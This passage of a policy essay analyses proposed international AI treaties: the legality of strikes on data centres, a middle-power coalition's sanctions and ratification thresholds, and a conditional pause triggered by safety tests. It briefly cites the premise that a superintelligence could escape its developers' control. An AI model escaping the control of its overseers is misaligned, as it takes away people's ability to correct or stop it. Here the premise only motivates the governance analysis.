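The article could have some legal effect among the parties. A state can consent to foreign military action on its territory and promise not to complain about it. Some treaties record such consent in advance. The African Union's founding act, for example, gives the union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. But a government facing such action would presumably try to withdraw its consent, and lawyers disagree about whether it could. The ban on aggression is also one of the few rules that states cannot set aside by treaty.

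Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the use of force against any state, and the parties to an AI agreement cannot remove that protection from a country that has not consented to the agreement. If they bombed its data centre, the country could defend itself, ask its allies for help and take the matter to the UN. The parties' promise not to call the strike aggression would bind only the parties. A party that helped with an unlawful strike could share responsibility for it, although Article I of the agreement requires help only with "reasonable" measures and lets a party stand aside instead.

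The UN Charter allows states to use force only with Security Council authorisation or in self-defence. Scher and colleagues rely on self-defence. They argue that a superintelligence anywhere would threaten every state, and that the threat could grow so fast that states would have to act before the superintelligence existed.

Article 51 of the Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments think a state may also act just before an attack. The usual test comes from a dispute between the United States and Britain over Britain's destruction of the American steamer *Caroline* in 1837. It requires the need for self-defence to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A training run is hard to fit into this test because it may last for months and the people running it may intend no harm. According to MIRI, the danger would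 come from the AI escaping their control.

Some American and British lawyers prefer a broader test, under which an attack counts as imminent if a state would lose its last chance to prevent it by waiting. This test suits the drafters' argument better, because if they are right, nobody could stop a superintelligence once it was loose. But a government using it would have to show that stopping a particular training run was its last chance. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous. That uncertainty is a good reason to set a low limit on training, but it also makes imminence very hard to prove.

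A definition in Article II of the draft is meant to fill the gap. Under it, the parties assume that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A non-party never accepted this assumption and could dispute it by pointing to the dozens of models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP that people use every day.

Scher and colleagues also cite precedents, including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the 2025 air strikes on its nuclear sites. They say that precedents show only that states can take a measure, not that it will work. Precedents do not show that a measure is lawful either. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter.

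The law is less clear on cyber operations. Sabotage that physically destroyed thousands of chips would probably count as a use of force. A milder intrusion might be excused under the plea of necessity, which covers some breaches of international law that are the only way to avert a grave peril. That plea also requires the peril to be imminent.

The parties would therefore need Security Council authorization to lawfully strike a non-party that posed no imminent threat, and Russia, Britain or France could veto it even if the United States and China agreed.

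MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the institute's plan to the wartime alliance against Nazi Germany. It argues that some governments and companies want superintelligence too badly for threats to deter them, so members must make it impossible for them to succeed. It concedes that the danger is less clear than a hostile army and is not external in the same way. This difference matters because the wartime Allies could see whom they were fighting. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which analyzes the book's reasoning, finds that it argues "far less fully" for a treaty as the best remedy, or for enacting one now, than for the danger itself.

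Force would also be least useful against the most important outsiders. Bombing a data centre in Russia or India would risk nuclear war. A country too weak to retaliate would usually depend on imported chips, so the parties could stop it more safely by refusing to sell them.

### Starting without the superpowers

The middle-power proposal starts from the view that countries such as Germany or Brazil can neither win a race to superintelligence nor stop one alone. Their default is to ally with a superpower and hope that it respects their sovereignty after it wins, which the proposal calls the "Vassal's Wager". The proposal instead calls for these countries to band together and deter anyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence.

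The proposal leaves technical rules to an agreement like MIRI's and concentrates on making other states accept them. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and limit imports of their AI services. If an outsider crossed agreed red lines in its AI research, all members would escalate together:

1. They would tighten export controls.
2. They would impose targeted sanctions.
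3. They would move to broad embargoes.
4. They would isolate the country economically.

In extreme cases, the proposal would have members treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. That claim has the same legal weakness as MIRI's article, and the target could be a nuclear superpower.

The graduated penalties improve on the all-or-nothing Iran snapback because members could respond to a small breach without ending all cooperation. Acting together would also spread any retaliation across the group.

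But the members would have trouble detecting violations, because they would have no inspectors in American or Chinese laboratories and would depend on public announcements, leaks and their own intelligence. A company that kept its most dangerous research secret might face no penalty.

### Which coalitions would qualify

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of world GDP and at least 20% of world population. The threshold is meant to be high enough that members could put pressure on a superpower, but low enough to reach without one. It also protects early signatories, which would not have to confront the United States or China until enough others had joined.

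The shares below are approximate. They use International Monetary Fund estimates of GDP at market exchange rates and UN population figures, both for 2025.

| Coalition | World GDP | World population | Meets both tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union (EU) | 18% | 5% | No |
| EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia | 30% | 9% | No |
| India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 7% | 30% | No |
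| EU and India | 22% | 23% | Yes |
| EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea, Australia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 34% | 21% | Yes |

The rich democracies easily have enough GDP but not nearly enough people. Adding India, which has almost 18% of the world's population, is the simplest solution. Without India, the group would need about 900 million more people. Indonesia, Pakistan and Nigeria together have fewer than that, so at least four countries would have to join in India's place.

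The EU and India could bring the agreement into force by themselves, but only by a narrow margin. If EU members ratified separately and Germany, France or Italy stayed out, India and the remaining members would fall below the required 20% of world GDP. Measuring GDP by purchasing power would raise India's share and lower Europe's, but India and the whole EU would still qualify.

Neither test measures control over AI. A coalition of the EU and India would include ASML, which is based in the Netherlands, but none of the main makers of advanced processors or AI memory. Taiwan has less than 1% of the world's GDP and population, so it would add little to either total. Yet a coalition that included Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could stop most of the world's production of advanced AI chips. A third test based on chipmaking capacity would show more accurately when the group was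 strong enough to act. The population test seems more useful for legitimacy, because it prevents a few rich countries from starting the agreement on their own.

### Pressure on one member at a time

A critic of the proposal objected that Washington could deal with the coalition's members separately instead of fighting the whole coalition. It could make early defection attractive to each by offering one a trade deal and threatening another with tariffs. China has its own ways of doing the same.

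One of the drafters accepted the point, said they had not had time to address it in the first version, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defected. But the defence ultimately depended on leaders' conviction. Those who joined for superficial reasons might be easy to buy off, but it would be much harder to tempt leaders who thought that superintelligence would at best let the United States dismantle their country, in effect if not literally.

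The Iran deal supports the critic. Most large European companies left Iran after 2018, although their governments wanted them to stay. An AI coalition would have the same weakness, even if every prime minister in it feared superintelligence. Many members also rely on American troops or weapons. Heavy exit penalties might keep some of them in the coalition but would deter others from joining.

Compensation might work better. Members could pay into a fund for any country that Washington or Beijing singled out, much as the Multilateral Fund paid developing countries' costs under the Montreal Protocol. The EU already has part of this arrangement. Since the end of 2023, its law has allowed a joint response, including trade restrictions, when a foreign government uses economic pressure against a member state.

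If a few members left, the agreement would not automatically end. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not lapse merely because its membership falls below the number required for entry into force, unless the treaty says otherwise. The remaining members would still have to impose penalties that might no longer have much effect.

The same critic doubted that any economic pressure would work in time, because American or Chinese leaders who expected superintelligence within two to five years would accept enormous losses for a chance of decisive advantage. The drafter replied that this was why the proposal included self-defence, and that sanctions could at least give middle powers time to prepare a military deterrent. That reply is not very reassuring, since the plan would then depend on middle powers threatening a superpower with force.

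Forethought, a research organisation, gives middle powers nearly the opposite advice. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence. It thinks Washington needs countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to beat China, and that they should use this leverage to bargain for a share of the results in return for their help. Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* agrees with the coalition's supporters that middle powers are now responsible for building international safety rules, because the superpowers are not doing it.

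Which advice is better depends largely on what a government fears. Helping the United States in return for guarantees makes sense for a government that mainly fears being left behind, but a share of the results is worth little to one that fears nobody will be able to control the technology. Most governments would probably find the American bargain easier to accept, because they would benefit sooner and would not have to sanction their main ally.

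### Conditions that give absent states a veto

The 20% tests name no country, so no single state can block the agreement by refusing to sign. By contrast, the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect only after 44 listed states have ratified it. All 44 had nuclear reactors and took part in the final negotiations. Britain, China and Russia in particular did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel stayed free to test.

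Thirty years later, the treaty is still not in force, although more than 170 states have ratified it. Nine of the 44 are missing:

- India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed.
- China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999.
- Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying that it was matching the American position.

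India had announced before the vote that it would not sign, and it objected to the list as an attempt to pressure it. The list put no legal duty on India, but in practice it let India or any other listed state keep the treaty from binding anyone. The states that had ratified could hold conferences to encourage the others, but they could not drop the condition.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not taken effect, but its monitoring network of more than 300 stations and laboratories detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. Nobody can request an on-site inspection until the treaty takes effect. Members of an AI agreement in the same position might have satellites and shipping records but no right to enter a data centre.

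Conditions based on percentages can also give one country a veto. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed ratification by industrialised countries with at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States had about 36% and refused in 2001, which made Russia, with 17%, indispensable. Russia ratified in late 2004, months after the EU had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. India could have similar leverage under the middle-power proposal. Its absence would not block the agreement, but recruiting four large countries in its place would be hard enough that India could demand major concessions.

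A low ratification threshold does not guarantee that a treaty will take effect either. The Council of Europe's AI convention needs only five ratifications, three of them from Council members, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the convention had 19 signatures, including the EU's, but no ratifications.

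The 1967 treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone has a better solution. It was to take full effect only when every state in the region had ratified it and outside powers had accepted its protocols, but any state that ratified could waive those conditions for itself. By 1969, eleven states had put the treaty into force among themselves, while it took effect for Argentina, Brazil and Chile only in 1994.

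The MIRI draft has no article on entry into force. MIRI's *Summary* instead describes stages, starting with joint declarations, then direct communication channels and notice of major training runs. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 would be an early step of this kind.

An actual treaty capping AI training would have to require ratification by both the United States and China before it took effect, because neither would accept a cap without the other. Also requiring ratification by Russia, Israel or every chipmaking country would let each of them demand concessions in return. The treaty could instead require that the ratifying states together hold a set share of world chipmaking capacity, and let willing states waive that requirement and start inspections among themselves.

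### A pause that depends on safety tests

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would allow large training runs until tests showed they had become too dangerous. The idea first appeared in 2024 in Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*. It built on a suggestion by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others that developers should commit to act if an AI system showed certain dangerous abilities.

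In 2025, Scholefield and colleagues turned the idea into a list of provisions. Government AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and test every model above it during development, with the institutes having access to the model's inner workings. If an institute found an unacceptable risk of loss of control, other malfunction or malicious use, the state concerned would have to make sure development paused. The rules would ideally cover both military and civilian models, and would make no exception for an international laboratory.

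This is easier to accept than a ban, because a government that doubts the danger can sign without giving anything up at first. But the condition depends on tests that do not yet produce clear results. Scholefield and colleagues note that Britain's institute has said its evaluations cannot certify that a system is safe. A worrying result can also be ambiguous, since a model that answers hard biology questions may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon.

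Choosing the judge is just as difficult. Security rules may prevent an institute from fully testing another country's models, so each institute would probably test its own country's models, and the others would have to trust the results. The American institute would thus decide whether American companies had to stop. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which renamed it in 2025 and gave it a more commercial mission. China had no official institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, though five Chinese organisations together did similar work. An agreement could reduce the conflict of interest by letting the other side's experts watch the tests, or by requiring a pause if either side's institute found an unacceptable risk. The second rule would encourage false alarms, so the pause would need to be short unless further tests confirmed the finding.

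Scholefield and colleagues say the treaty must include the United States and China to be effective, but set no rules for the conduct of non-members. They favour trade benefits and shared access to AI as incentives to join, and cite research that found treaties more effective when they concerned trade or finance and included enforcement.

Those incentives would be weakest during a pause, when the treaty would depend on them most. If an institute found an American model too dangerous and the members paused similar work, a company in a non-member state could continue, giving its government a chance to take the lead. The provisions include no chip ban or penalty, and they give members no right to resume if the outsider came close to catching up. Members would need to agree on their response before the first pause, because otherwise the company that had just stopped would have the strongest argument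 for starting again.
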